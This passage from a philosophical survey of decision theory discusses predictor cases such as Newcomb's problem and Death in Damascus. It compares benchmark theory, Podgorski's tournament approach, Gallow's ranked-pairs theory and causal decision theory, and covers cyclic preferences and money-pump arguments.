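The two-option rule compares sums, so an obvious way to extend it to more options is to score each option by adding up its values conditional on each choice the agent might make. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* gives a case where this goes wrong. Suppose the man could also go to Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother would torture and kill him. If Death predicts that the man will go to Babylon, he leaves the killing to his brother and goes to Aleppo.

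| Option | Foresees Aleppo | Foresees Damascus | Foresees Babylon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1,500 |

Adding Babylon makes the man go to Damascus, although Babylon is the worst option in every state. This is because Babylon gives Death another reason to be in Aleppo, and this counts in the sum against staying there.

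Adding a harmless third option can cause the same problem. Suppose the man has two equally comfortable houses in Aleppo and treats staying in each as a separate option. Death would wait in Aleppo if he foresaw the man staying in either house, so the totals for Aleppo and Damascus would be the same as in the table, and the man would leave Aleppo because he owned a second house there. Gallow calls such duplicates clones, and notes that causal decision theory has this problem too if the agent always starts out thinking it is equally likely to choose each option.

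To avoid this, we can compare the options two at a time and ignore what would be true if the agent chose something else. X's margin over Y is then X's degree of ratifiability minus Y's. Aleppo beats Damascus by 200, and both beat Babylon, whether or not the other options are available.

The pairwise results can form a cycle. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden described three crates that a perfect predictor has filled as follows.

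| Crate | Predictor foresees A | Predictor foresees B | Predictor foresees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A by 1, since an agent who takes A could have had 1 more from B. C beats B by 1, since an agent who takes B gets nothing and could have had 1 from C. A beats C by 1,000, since an agent who takes A gets 1,000 and would have got nothing from C. The ratifiability test doesn't help, because only C passes it, and an agent who takes C is certain to get nothing.

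According to Gallow, Barnett accepts that an agent's preferences may run in cycles like this one. But an agent facing all three crates still has to take one, and its preferences don't determine which one.

### Holding a tournament

Podgorski answers this by treating the menu as a round-robin tournament. The agent compares each pair of options, X and Y, twice, once as they would look if it had chosen X and once as they would look if it had chosen Y. The option with the higher total across the two comparisons beats the other. Podgorski then uses a rule from voting theory to pick the winners of the tournament, and the agent may choose any of them.

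One such rule lets the agent choose any option in the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, it is the only member. If three options beat each other in a circle, as the crates do, the agent may choose any of them. The agent may also choose any of the three boxes that produced a cycle in benchmark theory.

Another is the uncovered set. X covers Y if everything that beats X also beats Y, and either something beats Y but not X, or X beats something that Y doesn't. The winners are the options that nothing covers. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. All four are in the top cycle. But B covers C, because only A beats B, and both A and B beat C. The uncovered set therefore leaves out C and keeps the other three.

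Podgorski uses the top cycle to illustrate the approach and doesn't argue that it is the best rule. It is the most permissive of the serious candidates, since every plausible alternative selects only options in the top cycle. It still handles the cases that were problems for benchmark theory. A dominated option is permissible only if the option that dominates it is too, and adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible.

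In the case of the reunion in Babylon, the tiny improvement that changed benchmark theory's verdict only reduces Aleppo's lead over Babylon from 101 to 100.99, so the man still stays at home.

The tournament also recommends the coin that Death can't predict, even if it costs the man 1. Causal theorists had trouble recommending it even when it was free. If he buys the coin, he can expect to do 1 worse than if he had simply picked a city. If he picks a city, he can expect to do 499 worse than if he had bought the coin. The coin therefore beats each city by 498.

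Comparing options in pairs can also lead the agent to reject the only ratifiable option, and Pruss has a good argument that rejecting it is sometimes right. Suppose a perfect predictor fills three boxes as follows.

| Box | Foresees A | Foresees B | Foresees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

Only C is ratifiable. Now suppose we reduce the amounts to $51 in A and $50 in B for the cases where the predictor foresees A or B. A is now ratifiable and clearly better than C. Making A and B worse can't have turned C from the right choice into the wrong one, so C can't have been right before. In a tournament with the original amounts, A beats both of the others.

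The approach also applies to cases without predictors. Podgorski points out that an agent's values, like its beliefs, can depend on its choice. For example, someone deciding which of two children to adopt may care most about the welfare of their own child, and which child that is depends on the decision. Each choice then gives its own way of comparing the two options, and a tournament can combine these comparisons as it does in cases with predictors.

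The crates are the approach's weak point. If only A and B are available, the agent must take B, but adding C makes A permissible as well, which violates contraction consistency. Podgorski thinks this is tolerable, since each crate loses to another and none is unequivocally the best. But the top cycle also permits C, which loses to A by 1,000 and beats B by only 1. An agent who takes C is certain to get nothing, and beating B by 1 does not seem enough to justify that choice.

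### Dropping the weakest preference

Gallow's theory uses the same margins as the tournament but takes their size into account. Gallow thinks evidential decision theory is right to let an agent consider what its choice would reveal, but wrong about which news matters. On this view, the agent should ignore news about what the world has provided, such as that the opaque box is full, and count news about the good it can do, such as that one option would improve on the other by 1,000. X's margin over Y measures how much better the news about X's improvement on Y is than the news about Y's improvement on X.

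Each pairwise win gives the agent a reason to prefer the winner, and a larger margin gives a stronger reason. The agent goes through these preferences from strongest to weakest, striking out any that would complete a cycle with those it has already kept. Voting theorists call this method ranked pairs, and Gallow took it from the economist Nicolaus Tideman. In the cycle among Gallow's three boxes, the first beats the second by 115, the second beats the third by 80, and the third beats the first by 15. The agent strikes out the preference for the third box over the first and takes the first box.

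When preferences tie, the agent considers the orders in which it could list them, subject to some consistency conditions, and may choose any option that comes first under at least one of those orders. With the crates, the agent keeps its preference for A over C. Its preferences for C over B and for B over A tie at 1, so it may strike out either. Striking out C over B leaves B ranked first, and striking out B over A leaves A ranked first, so the agent may take A or B but not C. This is better than allowing all three, though it still permits A, which B dominates.

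Gallow proves that an option always comes first if it beats every other in pairwise comparisons, and always comes last if it loses to every other. Gallow also proves that adding a clone of an option, such as a second house in Aleppo, never changes whether another option is permissible.

The theory can, however, require the agent to choose a dominated option. In a case from Spencer and Wells, the agent points to a black or a white box and wins whatever is in it. The Frustrater has put $100 in the box it did not expect the agent to point to. It always predicts correctly if the agent points with its left hand, but does no better than chance if the agent points with its right. Suppose that using the right hand costs $1. Pointing to either box with the left hand is then $1 better than pointing to the same box with the right, whatever the Frustrater predicted. But people who use their left hand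 get nothing, while people who use their right get $49 on average.

Pointing to either box with the left hand beats pointing to the same box with the right by a margin of 2. Pointing to either box with the right hand beats pointing to the other box with the left by 98. These four preferences form a cycle. The agent ends up using its right hand, although the top cycle permits either hand.

Gallow accepts this exception to dominance. Every option in the case loses to another, so losing can't by itself disqualify an option, or as he puts it, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." His theory still follows dominance in Newcomb's problem, where there are two options and no cycle. His position is consistent, but causal theorists take both boxes because they think an agent should never choose an option that is certain to do less good than another. On Gallow's theory, that certainty is only a strong reason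 against choosing the option, and other reasons can outweigh it.

The theory also removes cycles only within a single menu. If the agent is offered just the first and third of Gallow's boxes, it has one preference on its list and nothing to strike out, so it takes the third. When offered the other pairs, it takes the first over the second and the second over the third. Its choices from pairs therefore form the same cycle as Barnett's, though it ranks all three boxes transitively when they are available together. Gallow regards cyclic preferences as irrational, so a defender of the theory has to explain why a cycle across menus is more acceptable than one within a menu.

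### Why one fixed score leads back to evidential decision theory

Perhaps some cleverer formula could avoid all this by combining the conditional values into a single score for each option. Podgorski proves that none can, in what he calls the self-esteem theorem. It has two premises:

- Each option has an overall score, which depends only on the conditional values of the options on the menu.
- How the scores of X and Y compare depends only on V_X(X), V_X(Y), V_Y(X) and V_Y(Y), so a third option makes no difference.

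The comparison therefore depends only on V_X(X) and V_Y(Y). Podgorski calls V_X(X) the self-esteem of X, because it is the value X has supposing the agent chooses it.

A variation on Newcomb's problem shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent may take a cheque for $1 million instead of any boxes. The predictor also fills the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take the cheque.

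| Option | Agent learns it takes one box | Agent learns it takes both | Agent learns it takes the cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Cheque | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The four values that compare taking one box with taking the cheque are all $1 million, so those two options must have the same score. But someone who wants to take both boxes in the ordinary problem will probably prefer a certain million to taking both. An agent who takes both ends up with $1,000 and could have had the million, while an agent who takes the cheque misses only an extra $1,000. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because taking both boxes would have to score higher than taking one box and lower than taking the cheque.

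The general proof works the same way. For any X and Y, we can add a third option that ties with X in this way, and choose its values relative to Y as we like. Y must compare with X as it does with the new option, so V_X(Y) and V_Y(X) can't affect how X and Y compare.

V_X(X) is the evidential value of X, so evidential decision theory is the only sensible rule that satisfies both premises. (A rule that gives every option the same score also satisfies them.) Podgorski gives up the premise that each option has an overall score, and instead compares options in pairwise matches that don't depend on third options. Benchmark theory and Gallow's theory rank all the options on a menu, but third options can affect the ranking. Evidential theorists keep both premises and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

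Podgorski's second premise, which he calls "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is about how two options compare, while contraction consistency is about which options an agent may choose. Suppose an agent ranks A above B when only those two are available, but ranks C first, B second and A third when C is available too. If it takes C from every menu that includes C, it satisfies contraction consistency but violates Podgorski's premise, because adding C reversed the order of A and B. An agent that always takes the option with the highest score can't satisfy the premise and violate contraction consistency. If other options never affect how two scores compare, an option with the highest score on a large menu also has the highest score on any smaller menu that contains it.

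### Options as voters

Briggs had already proved a related result in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, which treats each option as both a candidate and a voter. The voter for option A is the future self who has chosen A, and that self ranks the candidates by their values conditional on that choice.

As Podgorski restates it, the theorem shows that no overall ranking can satisfy two premises. The first, which resembles what economists call the Pareto principle, is that A must rank above B if every voter likes A at least as much as B and some voter likes A more. The second, which might be called self-sovereignty, is that the ranking of A and B must depend only on the votes of A's and B's voters, so changing how C's voter sees things can't affect it. This second premise is weaker than Podgorski's own, because it lets the values that A's and B's voters assign to C affect the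 ranking.

Three options are enough to produce the conflict.

| Candidate | Value to A's voter | Value to B's voter | Value to C's voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The voters for A and B both prefer A to B, and only C's voter disagrees. By self-sovereignty, we can change C's vote without affecting how A and B rank, so suppose C's voter is indifferent between them. Then A ranks above B by the Pareto-like premise. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C because the voters for B and C both prefer B to C, and C ranks above A because the voters for C and A both prefer C to A. The ranking would therefore have to be cyclic.

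The values rotate in the same way as the payoffs that produced the cycle in regret theory. The same pattern occurs in voting, where the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Causal decision theory violates self-sovereignty, because an agent who thinks it might choose C gives some weight to how A and B would compare if it chose C. Evidential decision theory violates the Pareto-like premise, because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem even though both voters prefer taking two.

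Wedgwood also has to reject the Pareto-like premise. He evaluates each option with the probabilities conditional on choosing it, so what the agent would think after choosing C has no bearing on A or B. That is a reason to accept self-sovereignty, and anyone who accepts self-sovereignty must deny that unanimity settles every comparison. So benchmark theory picks Babylon over Aleppo unless Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes Babylon first. But the exclusion rule gives up self-sovereignty instead, because whether A dominates B can depend on how they compare in the state where the predictor foresees C.

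Briggs doesn't choose between the premises, and concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want. Podgorski can reply that the theorem, like his own, is about overall rankings, which a tournament doesn't produce. This reply is only partly successful, because a tournament still divides the options into permissible and impermissible. In the case of the three crates, every voter ranks B at least as high as A, and one ranks it higher, yet the top cycle permits both.

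### The price of stability

A third result concerns the Sure Thing Principle. Savage's version lets an agent ignore any state in which two options have the same payoff. The broader version here requires only that the options be equally good in that state. Suppose that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether some event happens, and that A and B are equally good if it doesn't. According to the principle, A is then at least as good as B overall exactly when A is at least as good as B if the event happens.

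In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow proves that the principle conflicts with stability, a feature that all the new theories share. A theory is stable in his sense if it can rank the options using only their values in each state and the probabilities of the states conditional on each choice, so that the agent's expectations about what it will choose have no effect. Causal decision theory isn't stable, because its advice can change as the agent makes up its mind. Gallow argues that a permission that expires whenever anyone uses it isn't a real permission.

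The proof has four premises:

- The theory is stable, and its ranking of the options on any menu is complete and transitive.
- It satisfies the Sure Thing Principle.
- For an agent who is neutral about risk, an even chance of $100 is as good as a certain $50, so only the conditional expected values matter.
- An option is irrational if some number is higher than anything it could pay and lower than anything any other option could pay.

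The last premise is much weaker than the usual dominance principle, and even evidential theorists accept it.

Two versions of the Damascus case show the contradiction. In both, the man cares only about surviving. In one, there is a 10 per cent chance that Death will go to Damascus whatever he foresaw, and otherwise Death goes to the city where he foresaw the man would be. If Death is going to Damascus regardless, the man should stay in Aleppo. If Death is going where he foresaw the man would be, the two cities are symmetrical and so equally good. By the Sure Thing Principle, staying is better.

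In the other version, Death tosses a fair coin to pick his city for one in five of the people he expects to stay and for none of those he expects to leave. Otherwise he goes to the city where he expects to find the person. The two cities are equally good if Death tosses a coin, and by symmetry they are also equally good if he doesn't. By the Sure Thing Principle, the man should be indifferent.

But the chances of survival are the same in both versions.

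| News the man receives | Chance of surviving in Aleppo | Chance of surviving in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in Aleppo | 10% | 90% |
| He goes to Damascus | 100% | 0% |

A stable theory for someone neutral about risk must therefore give the same advice in both versions, so it can't recommend staying in one and be indifferent in the other.

Barnett's rule recommends staying in both versions, because the man would lose 80 percentage points by staying and 100 by leaving. It therefore violates the Sure Thing Principle in the version with the coin. The principle lets an agent ignore a possibility in which the options are equally good, even if one choice makes that possibility more likely than the other. But such a possibility shrinks the expected loss from only one choice, and Barnett's rule compares the sizes of those losses. Given the Sure Thing Principle and the other premises, a stable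 theory would have to ignore their sizes, so it would also have to treat Aleppo and Damascus as equally good for the man who would rather die at home.

Causal decision theory satisfies the Sure Thing Principle but not stability, and Gallow prefers to keep stability and reject the principle. That is a real drawback, because each step of the man's reasoning about the coin looks sound. Regret theorists make the opposite choice, keeping a principle of this kind and giving up transitivity.

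Gallow also proves a version with a weaker principle, which applies only when A and B lead to the same outcome if the event doesn't happen. To get a contradiction, he assumes that the agent can delete any option that is irrational under the last premise above and then choose as if it had never been available. Suppose one of three boxes contains $100, and the agent's choice is evidence about which one.

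| News the agent receives | Chance it is in A | Chance it is in B | Chance it is in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| It takes B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| It takes C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

A stands to B as B does to C and C does to A, so all three boxes must be equally good in a transitive ranking. But A and B both pay nothing if the money is in C, so the agent can compare them by supposing that C is empty and deleting it. If the agent then learned that it takes A, it would value A at $40 and B at $60. If it learned that it takes B, it would value A at about $33 and B at about $67. B is worth more than $50 either way and A is worth less, so B must be better than A, which contradicts the tie.

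The same steps show that C is better than B and that A is better than C. An agent who accepted this cycle would avoid the contradiction, and Barnett's rule does rank B above A, C above B and A above C here. But accepting cycles doesn't help with the two versions of the Damascus case, which involve only two options and so can't produce a cycle.

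## Cycles that arise in causal decision theory itself

Causal decision theory gives each option an expected utility based on the agent's present beliefs, without scoring it against the other options, so the ranking at any one time is transitive. But when the menu changes, the agent's beliefs about what it will choose change too, and these can affect its beliefs about the state. Its choices from different menus can then form a cycle.

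### Utility Cycle

Gallow shows this with a case called Utility Cycle. The agent may take one of three boxes, which a predictor has filled as follows. A negative amount is a bill the agent has to pay.

| Box | Predictor foresees A | Predictor foresees B | Predictor foresees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10 per cent of the time. These figures stay the same when only two boxes are on offer, so the predictor sometimes predicts a choice the agent can't make.

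Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. If it learns that it takes A, it expects $0 from A and 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $70 from B. If it learns that it takes B, it expects −$70 from A and $0 from B. Either way, B is better by $70, so the agent should take B. By the same reasoning, it should take C over B and A over C.

This argument relies only on a minimal causal principle. In a choice between X and Y, if V_X(X) is greater than V_X(Y) and V_Y(X) is greater than V_Y(Y), the agent must choose X. Wedgwood, Barnett, Podgorski and Gallow accept this principle, as do the equilibrium theorists Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce, so none of their theories avoids the cycle.

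The principle goes beyond dominance, since A pays $200 more than B if the predictor foresaw C. A causal theorist could therefore keep dominance and reject the principle. But B has the higher expected utility whatever probability the agent assigns to taking either box, so it is hard to see what would justify taking A.

Evidential decision theory avoids the cycle because it values each box at V_X(X), which is zero for all three. But the same way of valuing options leads it to recommend giving up a guaranteed $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and, in Gallow's smaller version, spending $60 of the orphan's money to keep him quiet. Gallow objects more generally that the theory recommends options the agent knows it would reject if it were better informed.

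### Pairwise preferences and preferences proper

When all three boxes are available, the causal agent's ranking depends on what it expects to do. If its probabilities of taking A, B and C are a, b and c, the boxes have these expected utilities:

- A: 70 × (c − b)
- B: 70 × (a − c)
- C: 70 × (b − a)

An agent who gives A a probability of 50 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent values them at −7, 21 and −14. This ranking is transitive, but it changes as the agent leans towards one box or another. Leaning towards B makes C look better, and leaning towards C makes A look better. The only equilibrium is a probability of one third for each box, where all three are worth zero.

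Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, distinguishes an agent's actual preferences, which cannot cycle, from its "pairwise preferences", which can cycle even if the agent is rational. As Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*, an agent's actual preferences reflect how welcome each option would be given its present beliefs. Its pairwise preference between two options is the one it would have on the assumption that it will take one of those two.

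Utility Cycle fits this description. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of one third for each box. If it assumes that it will take A or B, each gets a probability of one half, and B is worth 35 and A is worth −35. If it assumes instead that it will take B or C, B is worth −35 and C is worth 35. B's value changes because the agent's beliefs about what the predictor foresaw change. In regret theory, by contrast, the agent's beliefs about the state are the same in every comparison, and the cycle comes from how it weights differences.

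Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a rational choice from the full menu, and vicious if it can't. Cycles of Sobel's kind are always benign, because the agent's preferences over the full menu are transitive. So the agent doesn't have inconsistent preferences at any one time. But this doesn't protect it from someone who only offers it two options at a time, since each offer changes its beliefs.

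### Paying for nothing

Like other pairwise cycles, Utility Cycle violates contraction consistency unless no box is permissible when all three are offered together, which doesn't help an agent who has to take one.

The order of the offers also matters. Suppose the agent first decides whether to take A, and chooses between B and C only if it declines. It knows that it would then take C, so its first choice is in effect between A and C, and it takes A. If the first offer is B, the agent knows that declining would lead it to A, so it takes B. By the same reasoning, it would take C if C came first. The agent therefore takes whichever box is offered first, even though it knows all the offers in advance and learns nothing along the way.

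The agent will even pay to change the order. Suppose A will come first unless the agent pays $60, in which case B will. Paying leads to B and not paying leads to A. B is better by 70, so the agent pays.

In another version, an assistant collects the box, and the predictor foresees which box the assistant will finally take. The agent asks for A. The assistant then offers to take B instead for $60, and rules out C. If a is the agent's probability of ending up with A, keeping A is worth 70a − 70 and switching is worth 70a − 60, so the agent pays to switch. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help the agent, because the assistant will also offer to swap B for C, or C for A, on the same terms.

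The box the agent ends up with has an 80 per cent chance of being empty, a 10 per cent chance of containing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of containing a bill for $100. The agent therefore loses $60 on average. It may find the $100 and come out $40 ahead, but it will always do $60 worse than if it had asked for the same box at the start and refused to switch.

Causal theorists usually explain why they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor offered them less money. Gallow thinks they can't give that explanation here, because an agent who was indifferent between the boxes would never pay to switch and would keep the $60 in the same environment.

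### When a new option is relevant

Gallow accepts the minimal principle anyway, and denies that it conflicts with contraction consistency properly understood. Contraction consistency applies only if the smaller decision is part of the larger one. On a simple view, this holds if the options they share have the same payoffs in each state and the same conditional probabilities. Gallow adds that the extra options must not create a cycle with the old ones. When C joins A and B, the agent gains a reason to prefer A to B, because A is preferable to C and C is preferable to B. C is therefore relevant to the choice between A and B, and contraction consistency doesn't apply.

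If the principle instead required the agent to be equally likely to take each shared option in both decisions, it would almost never apply. The probabilities of A and B add up to one when they are the only options, so they could stay the same when C is also available only if the agent were certain not to take C. If the principle required the states to have the same probabilities, thinking about a decision would turn it into a different one, because those probabilities change as the agent deliberates.

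Gallow compares adding box C to adding a drink to the options at the boss's house. A guest might choose soda over beer, but choose beer if whiskey is also available, because the whiskey changes what the other two drinks signal. This comparison seems weak because whiskey changes something the guest cares about, while C changes neither the payoffs of A and B nor what choosing them indicates. C only adds a cycle, which is what Gallow needed to defend.

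Gallow's definition would also excuse the minimax regret agent who switched from C to B when A was removed, but not the cupcake robot, because only the minimax regret agent's pairwise choices formed a cycle.

It also does not excuse orthodox causal decision theory in another of Gallow's cases. If a predictor predicted that the agent would take box F or its duplicate F\*, it put $50 in each of those boxes and nothing in box G. If it predicted G, it put $60 in G and nothing in the others. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent who starts out equally likely to take each of the three boxes values F at $30 and G at $24, so it may take F. Without F\*, an agent who starts out equally likely to take either box values F at $25 and G at $30, so it must take G. Removing the duplicate of F therefore makes F impermissible, even though the case involves no cycle.

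### A tragedy of the commons within one person

Gallow admits that no definition will recover the $60. The reply is that an agent who can't bind its future self is like a series of separate people. Herders who each act rationally can ruin a shared pasture, and an agent's successive selves can likewise leave the agent worse off by each choosing rationally. Evidential agents also do predictably worse than causal ones in some sequences of choices, including one devised by Ian Wells. Gallow concedes that a causal theorist who gives this reply can no longer use Wells's case against evidential decision theory.

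Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that herders get into trouble because each cares most about their own animals. If they all cared only about the total good, there would be no tragedy. In Utility Cycle, the agent cares about its total payoff at both stages, so its earlier and later selves have no conflict of interest. This seems right, so Gallow's analogy doesn't explain the loss.

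Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem than Gallow allows. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and two agents each start by asking for A. The evidential agent will keep A, so A contains nothing and B contains $100. The causal agent will switch to B, so A contains a bill for $100 and B contains nothing. Paying $60 to avoid a $100 bill is sensible, and the causal agent faces the bill because the predictor foresaw that it would switch.

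This explains why switching looks reasonable at the second stage, but the excuse is weaker than in Newcomb's problem, where someone who takes both boxes usually finds that the million was never available. Here, both agents start with one empty box, one containing $100 and one containing a bill. Schwarz accepts that causal agents don't have worse options at the first stage.

An agent who could choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it would do better. Schwarz considers all six combinations of an initial box and a decision about switching. The only equilibrium is an even split between the three plans that don't involve paying, so the agent would keep its $60. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, regards being unable to commit to a plan in this way as a misfortune, not a fault. That may excuse the agent, but it doesn't show that paying later is a good choice.

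### Losing money without a cycle

Causal agents can also lose money when their preferences don't cycle. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not buy, and its predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

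The box the buyer chooses has only a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so buying it loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. But at least one box must contain $3, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 0.5. After subtracting the $1 price, that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so the causal agent buys it.

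A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes its prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, it offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent who followed evidential decision theory on Monday, but knew it would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday, would also pay.

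The newer theories don't avoid this. Suppose the seller's mistakes are evenly split. A buyer who learns that it is buying a box expects this to leave it $0.25 worse off than declining would. A buyer who learns that it is declining becomes 87.5 per cent sure that each box is full, and expects to end up about $1.63 worse off than if it bought one. Barnett's rule, Gallow's theory and Podgorski's tournament therefore all favour buying. So does benchmark theory, which scores each box at about −0.71 and declining at −1.08. All of them would also have the buyer pay the $0.20 on Monday.

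### Can the causal agent refuse?

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If it is right 55 per cent of the time about which box the buyer takes, it can reduce the prize to $2.10. The causal agent still expects to gain at least $0.05 from one of the boxes, and the seller still makes about $0.05 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether an argument that some related problems can't arise also applies to this one.

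A buyer who tosses an unpredictable coin to choose a box makes $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and a buyer who thinks one box is slightly better will buy that one. The seller can also empty both boxes if it sees the buyer toss a coin, which makes tossing worse than declining. Without a coin, the ratifiability test doesn't help, because all three options (buying the first box, buying the second, and declining) fail it.

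Schwarz prefers a version of causal decision theory in which a choice must maximise expected utility at the moment the agent makes it. An agent who follows this theory can't rationally settle on either box, or on declining. It should stay undecided, and it makes a profit if the seller can't foresee its eventual choice. If the seller can foresee that choice, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz finds declining intuitively better, but could understand someone who said that no option is then permissible or forbidden. That conclusion would be odd, given that the agent can decline at no cost.

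This kind of theory does better against a related trap by Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?* Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if not. An agent who presses and bets loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right. An agent who starts out expecting to press may do both, but one who looks for the best equilibrium doesn't press, takes the bet and expects to win $0.50.

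Risk aversion lets a causal theorist play it safe in Spencer and Wells's case, as Solomon argues, but it protects this buyer only temporarily. Suppose the buyer squares the probabilities of good outcomes and gives each box a 50 per cent chance of being full. A box is then worth $3 × 0.25 − $1 = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But once it is confident it will decline, it becomes 87.5 per cent sure that each box is full. A box then seems worth about $1.30, and the buyer wants one again.

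The buyer could also choose a policy for both days at once. This avoids paying on Monday, but it doesn't help when there is only one offer, and it can make an irrelevant earlier choice matter. If the buyer faced Newcomb's problem and had to decide whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor observed them, the best policy from that point would include taking one box. Without the peppermint decision, the buyer would have no earlier point at which to choose a policy, and would take both boxes.

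A causal theorist might reply that changing one's mind over time isn't always irrational. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor observes it, but takes both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change of mind, because the agent loses its influence over the prediction in between. The agent loses no comparable influence between Monday and Tuesday.

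They suggest a more promising change: letting the buyer consider several probability assignments and judge each option by the assignment that is worst for it. For each box, at least one assignment makes it probably empty, so the buyer declines. An agent who follows this rule also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the change doesn't prevent Utility Cycle. If the assignments differ only in how likely the agent is to take each box, B is better than A by 70 under every one of them, so an agent who has asked for A will still pay $60 to switch to B.

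## Whether cyclic preferences lead to sure losses

The causal agent in Gallow's Utility Cycle pays $60 because its choices from pairs of boxes form a cycle. Many philosophers and economists think that any cycle exposes an agent to such losses, and that cyclic preferences are therefore irrational. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey.

Gustafsson (2022) retells it as a story in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige. The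 dean charges $20 for each swap, first from full to assistant, then from assistant to associate, and finally from associate back to full. The candidate ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

People have called someone in this position a "money pump" since 1965. Gustafsson suggests that Davidson and his colleagues may have intended the milder complaint that someone with these preferences would regret whichever post they chose.

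### Pumping a regret-averse agent

The same thing can happen to the regret-averse agent from earlier, who squares differences in payoff. Over three equally likely states, A pays 30, 10 and 20; B pays 20, 30 and 10; and C pays 10, 20 and 30. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose the agent holds A and a trader charges 1 for each swap.

| Swap | Change in each state | Score for swapping |
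|---|---|---|
| A for B less 1 | −11, +19, −11 | −121 + 361 − 121 = 119 |
| B less 1 for C less 2 | −11, −11, +19 | 119 |
| C less 2 for A less 3 | +19, −11, −11 | 119 |

The agent makes all three swaps and ends up with A minus 3, which pays 27, 7 and 17, a loss of 3 in every state. Since the score depends only on differences, the trader can then repeat the swaps at the same price. The agent would pay up to about 2.4 for each swap.

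An agent that picks whichever gamble is more likely to turn out better is much easier to exploit. Its cycle runs the other way, and because it ignores the size of the differences, it would pay 9 for each swap. If it pays 9 to swap A for C, for example, it ends up better off by 1 in two states and worse off by 29 in the third. After three swaps it is back where it started and has paid 27, more than the gamble's average value of 20.

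### What the argument assumes

These losses show that cyclic preferences are irrational only if we accept some further premises. Gustafsson's main ones are roughly these:

- An agent who prefers one option to another would pay something, however little, to get it.
- The agent chooses according to its preferences among the options it can still get. Options that have gone make no difference.
- The agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, and predicts its own later choices when making earlier ones.
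- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent is likely to meet such a trader. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on luck, and says the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. Working out how much an agent with cyclic preferences will lose in practice therefore requires a different argument, about which offers the agent will actually receive.

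The other premises matter too. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, prove that an agent can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

Some critics object to the fourth premise because it seems to imply that sensible people are irrational. Suppose a trader makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a bit extra. Someone who prefers more money to less apparently ought to accept every offer, and so pays for nothing. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require accepting every offer. If it did, the agent would foresee at the first offer that they were going to lose money, and would refuse.

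In this case the agent misses a sure gain whatever it does, since it could always have accepted one more offer before stopping. Gustafsson therefore limits the premise to cases where the agent pays for something it could have kept, so missing a benefit doesn't always count as irrational.

### An agent that sees the trades coming

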